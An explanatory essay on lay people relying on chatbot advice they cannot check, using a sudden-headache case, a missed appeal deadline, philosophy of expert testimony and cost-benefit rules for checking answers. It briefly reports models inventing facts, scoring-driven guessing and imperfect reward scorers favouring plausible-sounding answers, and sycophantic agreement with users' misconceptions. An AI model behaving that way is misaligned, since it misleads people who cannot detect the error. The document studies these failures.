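# AI advice for people who cannot check it: missing background knowledge, overtrust and the risk of acting on one answer

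## Chatbot advice and the people who ask for it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language, using a large language model, which is a statistical model that a company has fitted to an enormous amount of text. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. People use chatbots to write letters and computer code, and also to get advice, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, whether two pills are safe to take together, or what happens if a tenant ignores a landlord's notice. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. This is the company's own count, and it includes people who want a healthier routine or help preparing for an appointment, so it is a poor guide to the number of risky decisions. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*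 (2026), a poll of American adults, most of those who used AI for health information gave speed as a major reason, and about one in five gave the cost of seeing a professional.

Many people who ask chatbots for advice are lay users, meaning they have no training in the subject of their question. The label depends on the question, so a cardiologist is a lay user when she asks about a tax deadline. Lay users ask because they don't know the answer, and for the same reason they may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's answer is good.

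### A sudden headache

A 20-year-old student is at the cinema on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a severe headache. His neck is stiff and light hurts his eyes. He asks a chatbot on his phone whether he should lie down or go to hospital. Three doctors wrote this case and nine others for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

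The doctors had in mind a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that needs emergency care. Most headaches have other causes, and for a migraine a dark room is decent advice. The sudden onset is a red flag, a sign that a problem may be dangerous and needs prompt expert attention. But the student notices the pain far more than how fast it started, and he has no particular reason to think the speed matters.

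The student is making a triage decision, which means judging how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. A nurse at an emergency desk does triage when she takes a patient with crushing chest pain before one with a sprained ankle. Bean and colleagues gave their participants five levels to choose from: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. The level a person chooses is called the disposition. If the student stays in bed, he is under-triaging, because he needs more urgent care than he has chosen.

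### How a chatbot produces an answer

Before the student types anything, the developer trains the model on text, much of it from the web. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a probability distribution over sequences of words. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, given the words so far. After "the headache came on", "suddenly" and "gradually" have high probabilities, while "cheese" has a probability close to zero. Developers then train the model further, in a stage they call post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions.

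When the student presses enter, the program joins his message to instructions from the company that he never sees, and sometimes to notes from his earlier chats. The model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Some versions use the same cycle to write out working before the answer.

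A chatbot usually chooses each word at random from the likely candidates, favoring the more probable ones. This is called sampling. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer, so two people who type the same question can get different advice.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, took 50 questions that patients had posted online and put each to ChatGPT three times, in separate conversations with no history. They then measured the overlap between answers to the same question, dividing the number of items two answers had in common by the number that appeared in either. For example, if one answer mentions self-care, a routine appointment and the emergency department, and another mentions only the first two, their overlap is two thirds. For levels of care, the overlap averaged about 0.70 with the default model of April 2026 and 0.75 with a model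 for paying subscribers. Answers typically mentioned three or four levels ("rest, but go to hospital if..."), so a different list does not necessarily mean a different recommendation.

*ALLMTS* (2026), a paper on an automated triage system, gives a more direct measure because each run had to end in a single urgency level. When a model with web search judged the same 50 scenarios repeatedly, the level it chose changed between runs for 13 of them. The paper's own system, which works through written clinical guidelines, matched the reference level on all ten runs for 47 of the 50. Much of the variation therefore comes from the product's design, and a general chatbot does not have to work through a guideline.

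With web search, the program finds pages that match the question and adds their text to the prompt before the model writes its answer. This brings in newer information and gives the reader links to follow. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that the model still gathers and summarises the material for the reader, and that its summary may misrepresent the page. The pages also change from one attempt to the next. In tests by Pu and colleagues, the webpages cited in two answers to the same question overlapped by only 17 to 18 per cent on average.

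A chatbot's advice also depends on the question, because its only information about the case is what the lay user chooses to type. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations from their study and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. In the most striking pair of transcripts, two people using OpenAI's GPT-4o both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who added that the headache had come on suddenly was advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

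Two transcripts can't establish that the missing detail caused the whole difference. Sampling might have produced some of it, and a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough without the word "suddenly". But the pair does illustrate a lay user's position, because the person in the dark room had no way of seeing the other conversation.

A doctor would have asked when the symptoms began, and chatbots now often ask for details too. In tests by Pu and colleagues, the default version of ChatGPT asked for more information in 76 per cent of its answers, the health version in 91 per cent and the subscribers' model in only 52 per cent. The tests were single exchanges, so they didn't measure how often a worried person reads to the end and replies.

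### Why a false statement reads like a true one

A confident, plausible falsehood from a language model is usually called a hallucination. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model of the time for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

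Their explanation starts with the first stage of training. Imagine using the model as a judge that sorts statements into valid and invalid, with half of the statements true and half of them random errors. The paper proves that a model's rate of error when it writes is tied to its rate of error when it judges:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

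Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_judge is the share of statements it would misclassify as right or wrong. The fraction is the number of valid statements, V, divided by the number of plausible errors, E. For a birthday it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is small after this first stage. If the model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones at all, err_judge is close to one half, and the bound implies that nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

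Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, but others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model is reliable on the common causes of headache, which thousands of pages describe, and less reliable on an unusual pair of medicines or the filing deadline of one local court.

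A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often fail to do so because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.8, and abstaining would score higher. They want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers in a similar way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points to another cause. Much post-training uses an automatic scorer in place of human judgement, and because the scorer measures truth imperfectly, training can favour answers that only sound right.

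Correct spelling and grammar, a calm clinical tone and a tidy list of next steps occur throughout a chatbot's training text, so the model reproduces them almost perfectly whether or not its facts are right. How smooth, complete and easy to read an answer is can therefore be only a very poor guide to its accuracy. Fluency is a somewhat better guide with people, because someone who doesn't know a subject well tends to hesitate or become vague, whereas a chatbot can invent a person's birthday and give an exact date.

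Advice can also be bad when every statement in it is true. "Resting in a dark room can ease a severe headache" is true, but it is the wrong thing for the student to read, and checking it for factual errors would not help him.

### Not knowing the subject and not knowing the tool

Discussions of chatbot advice often treat two kinds of missing knowledge as one. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a headache that peaks at once is more worrying than one that builds over an afternoon. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output, such as knowing that asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

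A person can understand how chatbots work without knowing the subject they are asking about, and vice versa. A neurologist who thinks of ChatGPT as a kind of encyclopaedia would still reject the dark-room advice on sight. A programmer who can explain sampling might follow it, because understanding sampling doesn't teach him about the brain. Sadeddine and colleagues see what they call LLM literacy as the best long-term remedy for overtrust. By this they mean that users should understand that answers may be wrong, verify sources and use the text with caution. That would give the programmer a reason to check the advice, but he still wouldn't know which detail to check.

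Many people misunderstand how AI systems produce answers. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a Searchlight Institute poll that asked Americans what an AI system does when it responds to a question. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 28 per cent chose the correct description, that it predicts words from learned patterns. Regular users did no better, at 27 per cent. The database explanation is a little less wrong now that the program may fetch web pages, but it still composes a new answer. Someone who believes the answer comes from a database would expect the same question to produce the same answer every time, and would see little point in asking twice.

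### Following an answer, and checking it

Verification means checking an answer against something unlikely to share its errors, such as a clinician, an official source or a measurement. The student can verify his answer by ringing a nurse and describing the pain. Asking the same chatbot again is a much weaker check, because the second answer comes from the same model and probably from the same incomplete description.

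Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, as the student does if he reads that he should lie down and goes to bed. He would be just as badly off if he read that he should go to hospital and dismissed the advice because it came from a machine. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A patient relies on a chatbot appropriately if she accepts the dose it gives only when it matches the leaflet in the box. Too little trust can also harm experts' decisions. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex cases than doctors who had access to it, possibly because the doctors resisted correct suggestions.

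To rely on advice appropriately, people need some sense of when their judgement of it is likely to be right. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A woman who feels 90 per cent sure of each of ten judgements, and is right about nine, is well calibrated. Fluent text can disrupt calibration by making readers confident without good reason. One participant in the experiment by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

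### Fewer errors, and whether anyone sees them

Those headache transcripts date from the autumn of 2024, and the chatbots of late 2026 are far more accurate than those of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reports that even the model it gave to free users in 2026 had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. It also says that ChatGPT can still make mistakes, and tells people to verify important information. Even rare errors can affect many people when so many ask. If one in a thousand of those 300 million got a seriously misleading answer in a given week, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 300,000 people.

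As errors become rarer, they may also become harder for a lay user to notice. Someone who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one, and as the crude mistakes disappear, those that remain may be the kind only a specialist would spot. Better models could also make errors easier to catch, if they flag their own doubts more often or ask about onset when the student doesn't know to mention it. Accuracy scores can't settle this because they measure the answers, not how readers respond to them. Researchers would need experiments in which lay people see mostly correct advice with an occasional error and have to decide what to do.

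## What a person needs to know to judge an answer

### Believing what one cannot check

Most of what people believe about medicine or law comes from what others have told them. The philosopher John Hardwig opened *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He could have looked into some of them but not all, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to read.

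Hardwig then describes a lay person who accepts an expert's claim. She hasn't done the research behind it and isn't competent to do it. She can't assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that her belief can still be rational if she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the claim. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which he finds absurd.

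Hardwig goes further and argues that a rational lay person will often decline to think for herself. If she insisted on working everything out alone, she would end up with crude and untested opinions. She may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good. In a footnote, Hardwig adds that a patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. A conversation with a chatbot can be a quick way to make such a diagnosis.

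Hardwig's argument fits deferring to a chatbot less well than deferring to a doctor, because it requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer meets that requirement when it repeats what a headache specialist wrote. But a chatbot can also invent a dose, as it invented Kalai's birthday, and the invented dose looks the same to the student as the specialist's, even though nobody ever had evidence for it.

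Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even very accurate systems have genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority whether or not it counts as an expert. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take the practical view that a system need not understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it. Reliability seems the right test for the student, but he still needs a reason to think this answer is reliable.

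### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig doubted that lay people could do much to find such reasons. He wrote that he might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but that to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor he would generally have to know what doctors know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was somewhat more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). He considered a novice, such as a juror, who hears two experts contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between them: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A chatbot user often has only one answer, so no disagreement alerts him to a possible error, but he can look for the same evidence.

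Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of what an expert says is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The student can check that his neck is stiff, but not what a stiff neck implies. Goldman suggests watching the experts debate instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, that is some evidence for the first. He warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, and expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than genuine experts who lack their rhetorical skill.

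A novice can ask a chatbot for as many reasons and objections as he likes, but he learns little from the replies, because they will be prompt and orderly whether the original advice was right or wrong. He also learns little if the chatbot comes to agree with him. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) examines sycophantic agreement, the tendency of chatbots to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, by comparing two chatbots designed to differ only when the user has a misconception. A novice with a misconception doesn't know he has one, so he can easily mistake the chatbot's agreement for confirmation.

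Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, and a user can collect it in a minute by asking a second chatbot. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it counts. Let H be the claim that the headache can wait until morning, and let X and Y stand for the first and second chatbot each asserting H. The two assertions together multiply the odds in favour of H by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

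Suppose the first chatbot answers "it can wait" for 80 per cent of headaches that can wait and for 20 per cent of those that can't. That answer multiplies the odds that the headache can wait by 80/20, or 4, which turns even odds into a probability of 80 per cent. If a second chatbot is equally good, makes its mistakes independently and gives the same answer, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to 94 per cent. But if the second chatbot repeats the first one's answer nine times in ten, whether that answer is true or false, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many of them there are.

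Two commercial chatbots probably fall somewhere in between. They learned from overlapping text, but a user can't estimate the overlap because, as Sadeddine and colleagues note, developers rarely publish full details of their training data. He has probably also pasted the same description into both, so if he left out the word "suddenly", neither chatbot saw it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. But when one missing fact misleads both chatbots, the second fraction will be close to 1 whether or not the principle holds in general.

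Credentials let people rely on other experts' judgement. A patient can infer from a doctor's medical degree that people who know medicine examined the doctor and were satisfied. The closest equivalent for a chatbot user is a test score, often one announced by the developer. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes the economist Cathy Wessells as saying that consumers generally put more trust in an independent third party than in a producer's claims. Even an honest score from an outside examiner describes only the model's average performance. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* separates recognising an expert from recognising which of the expert's judgements carry authority. A chatbot makes the second task unusually hard because it answers questions about migraine, car insurance and the rules of one local court in the same window, with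 nothing on the screen to show which subjects are beyond its competence.

Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Hardwig also accepts a conflict of interest as a good reason to refuse to defer. A chatbot has an advantage over some professionals here, since it earns no fee from the operation it recommends. But the company behind it benefits when users come back, and users can't see how far that interest shaped the training. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses an economic model to examine what happens when consumers can see an AI expert's objective. When they can see that the objective is the combined benefit of buyer and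 seller, they stop expecting the AI to give them too little treatment.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson cannot judge today whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that the car starts after a repair. If a mechanic repeatedly succeeds, the owner can infer that the mechanic knows something about engines.

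A regular chatbot user has perhaps hundreds of past answers to go on, but most of them may concern emails and recipes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares a chatbot with a washing machine, which people learn to trust by using it. But a chatbot's reliability varies with the question, so good answers about recipes are little evidence that its answers about headaches will be good. The developer may also replace the model without the user noticing.

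Levy thinks all five criteria are sensible, but that a novice can't apply them reliably where they are most needed, because that takes expertise. For example, judging whether scientists are independent enough of one another requires detailed knowledge of their field. In his view, people use the criteria to extend their trust in some sources to new ones. A chatbot's links work the same way. A link to a national health service helps a reader who already trusts that service, but a reader who trusts a supplement seller will feel just as reassured by a link to the seller.

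### Advice that stays hard to judge afterwards

Track records help only if people eventually learn whether the advice was right, and with much professional advice they never fully do. Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can inspect a coat before paying, and knows whether he likes a wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains hard to judge even after purchase. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) adds legal and financial services.

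Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the buyer of an expert's services doesn't know what he needs. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs well and the owner notices nothing wrong. He would notice if the mechanic did too little, because the car would still stall. They cite a Swiss finding that suggests how much this ignorance matters. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

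Chatbot advice is also a credence good, even when nobody is trying to sell anything. If the student goes to hospital and a scan finds no bleed, the advice to go may still have been right, given what anyone could have known that evening. The advice to lie down will look good if he wakes up well, although it may have been reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty people with his symptoms has a bleed. If a chatbot tells them all to lie down, nineteen will remember good advice for every one it endangers, and most of them would come to trust it more.

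### What knowing the subject consists of

A person can have some parts of domain knowledge and lack others, so the table sets out six parts separately, for the student and for an invented legal case. In the legal case, a tenant loses a dispute with her landlord. The court's decision is dated 1 March and reaches her by post on 8 March. She asks a chatbot how to appeal, and it correctly tells her that the time limit in this court is 21 days. She spends two weekends improving her arguments and files the appeal on 26 March.

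| What a user needs to know | The student's headache | The tenant's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to report | How quickly the pain reached its worst | The date on the decision and the name of the court |
| Which red flags to look for | Sudden onset, a stiff neck, fainting, confusion | Any mention of a time limit |
| What is common and what is rare | Migraine is common and a bleed is rare | Courts routinely enforce time limits, and extensions are exceptional |
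| What applies to this person | Blood thinners, pregnancy, or kidney disease that makes some painkillers unsafe | The country, the court and the type of case |
| What the answer has left out | Relief from a painkiller does not rule out a bleed | Which event starts the clock |
| What happens if the answer is wrong | Brain damage or death | She may lose the right to appeal |

The tenant counts 18 days since the letter arrived. In this court the time limit runs from the date of the decision, so she needed to file by 22 March and is four days late. She described her case honestly and the chatbot gave her the right number, but she didn't know that its answer left out when the 21 days start. "Within 21 days" sounds complete to anyone who doesn't know that time limits run from different events in different courts, so she could have checked the number against an official website and still missed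 the deadline.

The student goes wrong earlier, when he chooses which facts to report, as did many of the users whose conversations Bean and colleagues read. His knowledge of common and rare causes may even make things worse. He has probably heard of migraine and knows people who get it, and if he doesn't know the red flags, that knowledge would incline him to go to bed. Mentioning other medicines matters less for him, because he is young and takes none, but a grandmother's blood thinners could be the most important fact in her message.

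A chatbot can supply some of what the student needs to know. It can ask how fast the pain came on, or list the red flags and let him compare them with what he feels. This replaces a specialist judgement with a question he can answer. It can also tell him what would happen if its answer were wrong, which may be the most useful thing for him to know. Someone who knows that a few headaches are fatal within hours has enough reason to ring a nurse, even if he can't tell which ones.

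Omissions in an answer are hard to make up for, because the reader needs outside knowledge to notice them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question concerned the trial runs of a large array of microphones. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it never mentioned the main test, where the team had learned most of its lessons about improving the array. A developer who read the same answer noticed that it lacked important detail but missed a mistake about the order of the tests.

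Even scientists checking statements about their own work, where they had about as much domain knowledge as anyone can have, overlooked errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers. When ten other scientists used the list, it appeared to help them catch subtle fabrications and faulty citations that they had missed. That is a small sample, and questions about scientific papers are very different from questions about a headache, so how well knowledge protects people in everyday use has to be tested separately.

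### Why trusting a doctor is different

People manage without most of this knowledge when they see a professional. A patient can't judge her surgeon's technique, and a client hires a lawyer because he doesn't know the rules of the court. Both are usually right to trust the professional. Since nobody requires patients to understand medicine, it would be odd to require it of people who use chatbots.

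Patients can rely partly on other people's judgement of a doctor. Examiners who know medicine test her before she can practise, a regulator can take away her licence, and a patient can sue her if she is careless. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe other safeguards, such as separating doctors from pharmacies so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports experimental evidence that liability matters. In the experiment, 936 participants traded as sellers and consumers under 16 sets of rules, and only the seller knew whether the consumer needed the cheap or the expensive product. The market worked much better when sellers were liable, meaning that they had to provide a product good enough to solve the consumer's problem. Letting consumers verify which product they had received made little difference,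 as did letting them recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided a product that didn't solve the problem.

Real liability protects patients less than the liability in the experiment, which made inadequate treatment impossible. A court can only compensate a patient after the harm, and only if she discovers the mistake and can prove it. The sellers in the experiment were also tempted by money, but a chatbot doesn't profit from overlooking a bleed. Liability for chatbot advice would have to work mainly by giving the company a reason to test its product and fix the faults it finds.

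Examination probably makes the greater difference in these two cases. A doctor would test the student's neck and, if worried, order a scan. A lawyer would ask to see the tenant's letter and check its date. Both collect facts that the client doesn't know are important. A chatbot can do part of this, such as reading a photograph of a letter, but it can't test a stiff neck, and the tenant has to think of sending the photograph or agree to send it if the chatbot suggests it. Professionals also follow up, while a chatbot usually waits for the next message. The lawyer puts the deadline in her diary, and the doctor may arrange to see the patient again, which gives her a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

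Professionals can be wrong too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements may be no more accurate. This is a useful warning about forecasts and doubtful cases, but it is hard to believe of a neurologist who recognises a textbook bleed. Fees also influence professionals. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research showing that the rate of caesarean births responds to the difference between what insurers pay for caesarean and vaginal deliveries.

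Chatbots also have an advantage over doctors because researchers can test them on a scale that would be impossible with a person. They can give the same model ten thousand cases with known answers and repeat the test after every update. Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI systems to rest partly on competence demonstrated in this way. In principle, such testing would provide a great deal of the kind of evidence Goldman considers best.

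However, the tests have to resemble real use. A written case that includes the word "suddenly" tests a chatbot on information that the student never gave it. An average is also hard to apply to a single answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be competent and must show some sign of competence that the person asking can detect. If a model is right 98 times in 100 and its two wrong answers look like all the others, the user has reason to worry a little about every answer but can't tell which ones to reject.

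How much the missing safeguards matter depends on what the user would do otherwise. Some people in KFF's poll turned to AI because of the cost of seeing a professional. Hardwig thought that a lesser expert's opinion was still better than a lay person's own. For someone who would otherwise guess, a reasonably accurate chatbot may well be an improvement, even without a licence. The student has a better option, though, because he can ring a nurse, who will ask how his headache started.

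## The risk of acting on a single answer

Calling a nurse might take the student fifteen minutes, and he gains nothing if the chatbot was right. People who checked every answer this thoroughly would have little reason to use a chatbot, but if they never checked, they would eventually be harmed by a wrong one. Whether an answer is worth checking depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do.

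### When a check is worth its cost

In an invented case, a man wants to move his pension to a new provider and asks a chatbot whether he would lose any guarantees. The chatbot tells him he wouldn't. If that is wrong, the move will cost him £20,000, but he can ask an adviser first for £50.

Let p be the probability that the chatbot's answer is wrong, L the loss if he acts on a wrong answer, d the chance that the check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. On average, the check pays when

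$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If the chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time on such questions and the adviser catches 80 per cent of its errors, the left side is 0.02 × 0.8 × £20,000, or £320. That is well above £50, so he should ask the adviser even though the chatbot is very probably right.

Checks also go wrong in the other direction, when an adviser rejects a correct answer and the man gives up a good move. If f is the chance of such a false alarm and F is what it costs him, the rule becomes

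$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,F$$

With f at 5 per cent and F at £1,000, false alarms add £49 to the cost, and the check still saves far more than it costs. But out of 1,000 such answers, the adviser would reject 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones, so three quarters of the rejections would be mistaken. In medicine, where a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation, F may be large enough to change the decision about whether to check.

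The same arithmetic favours acting at once when little is at stake. If a bad recipe wastes £10 of food, a check that catches 80 per cent of errors is worth 16p. At these error rates, a £50 check pays only when the possible loss exceeds £3,125. Reversible decisions also need less checking, because L includes only harm that a person can't undo. If the man could cancel the transfer within a month at no charge, he could reasonably make it first and check the advice afterwards.

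In practice, people can reverse a decision only if they notice the mistake in time. The tenant with the 21-day limit could have corrected her error free of charge any day up to 22 March, but she didn't know she had made one.

Nobody using a chatbot knows p, but the man doesn't need an exact figure to apply the rule. Rearranging the first formula shows that his £50 check is worth paying for whenever p is above c/(d × L), which is about 0.3 per cent, or one wrong answer in 320. He only has to ask whether he has good grounds to think the chatbot is wrong less often than that. To be 95 per cent confident of it from experience alone, he would need about 960 correct answers in a row to similar questions.

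An average error rate can also mislead him about his own question. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 written radiology questions to 34 models, after a radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient. Without reference material, the models chose one of these options 12 per cent of the time on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53 and 97 per cent of the models chose one. Someone who asks one of those questions faces a much larger p than the average suggests.

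The rule also assumes that every pound lost matters equally. A man who would lose his home if he lost £20,000 should be willing to pay more than £320 for the check, for the same reason that people buy insurance. For the student, L is brain damage or death and c is a phone call, so the call makes sense even if the advice to lie down is almost certainly right.

### How risk builds up

A 2 per cent risk sounds small for one answer. Over fifty answers, if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

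$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

In practice, errors are probably not independent. A person tends to ask several questions about the same illness or dispute, and an early mistake can carry over into later answers. This clustering leaves the average at one error in fifty answers. It makes an error-free run of fifty more likely, but when errors do occur, they come several at a time.

Most of the fifty answers will concern things that hardly matter. Suppose only five lead to a decision with serious consequences. The chance that at least one of those five is wrong is about 10 per cent. If the person checks all five, with a check that catches 80 per cent of errors, the chance that an error gets through falls to about 2 per cent. A few well-chosen checks remove most of the risk, provided the person can tell which answers matter. Telling which answers matter is often easier than telling which are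 wrong, though, as the tenant's case shows, it isn't always easy.

### Compared with what else the person would do

If a mistake would cost £20,000, the expected loss from following the chatbot is £400, or 2 per cent of that amount. This loss can be judged only against the alternatives. The table compares them using invented figures, and it leaves out false alarms.

| What the person does | Chance of acting on a mistake | Expected loss | Price of the advice | Total |
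|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 10% | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Follows the chatbot | 2% | £400 | £0 | £400 |
| Pays a professional to handle it | 0.5% | £100 | £250 | £350 |
| Follows the chatbot after a £50 check | 0.4% | £80 | £50 | £130 |

On these numbers, using the chatbot without checking it is much better than guessing and slightly worse than asking the professional. The order depends on the figures, and a chatbot that was wrong 15 per cent of the time would be worse than guessing.

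The effect of getting no advice also varies. If they ask nobody, the man with the pension will probably leave his money where it is and lose nothing, but the tenant may never appeal. A chatbot does the most harm when someone acts on its answer though doing nothing would have been safe, or when someone who was about to seek help decides to wait because of its answer.

### Asking the same chatbot again

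The quickest check is to ask the same question again in a new conversation. Here c is half a minute, so the check is worthwhile even if d is low. The value of d depends on whether the chatbot repeats its mistakes.

A chatbot asked 100 questions might always answer 86 correctly and 6 wrongly, and get the other 8 wrong half the time, each time with the same wrong answer. It would then make 10 errors on average. If it were asked all the questions again, its two answers would match on an average of 96 questions: the 86, the 6 and about 4 of the 8. About 8 of those matching answers would be wrong, made up of the 6 and an average of 2 of the 8. Trusting only the answers that match would therefore reduce the error rate from 10 per cent to about 8.3 per cent.

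If each answer had instead carried an independent 10 per cent risk of error, accepting only matching answers would have cut the error rate to about 1.2 per cent. Repetition helps less here because the chatbot always gets the same 6 questions wrong. Asking five times and accepting only unanimous answers lowers the rate to about 6.8 per cent, and more repetitions cannot bring it below 6 in 92, or about 6.5 per cent.

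The second run contradicts only 2 of the first run's 10 errors, so d in the checking rule is 0.2. It also contradicts 2 of the 90 correct answers. When the two answers differ, the user learns that he needs a better check, but not which answer to believe.

*Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* tested an older model on dental radiology by asking it each of 30 questions 30 times. For half the questions, the answers varied in quality. All 30 answers were correct for seven questions and incorrect for four.

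In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method in which a model works through the same problem several times, sampling different lines of reasoning, and a program returns the most common final answer. This improves accuracy when the model is right more often than not. If the chatbot in the example got each of its 8 unstable questions wrong 30 per cent of the time instead of half the time, a vote over many runs would correct nearly all of them, but it would not correct the 6 it always gets wrong.

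In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, whatever their wording. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where q_i is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all amount to "go to hospital", the result is 0. If five say that and five say "stay in bed", it is 1. The method is good at exposing arbitrary inventions, such as the three different birthdays that a model gave for Kalai. Farquhar and colleagues did not design it to catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

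*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. It used 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected by putting hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those highly consistent answers were wrong. These were 2025 models answering very difficult questions, so the 48 per cent figure is not an estimate of the error rate for everyday questions, such as one about paracetamol. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent on the same questions but about as accurate, which suggests that the larger model's greater consistency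 did not reflect greater knowledge.

Wind and colleagues found much the same in radiology. They had eight models answer each question up to 20 times and took a majority vote. This only raised accuracy without reference material from 79.3 to 80.0 per cent and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent. Across all 34 models, a confidence score based on the stability of the answers averaged 94.9 per cent for correct answers and 87.8 per cent for high-risk errors. A user who repeated such a question a few times would rarely notice this difference in stability.

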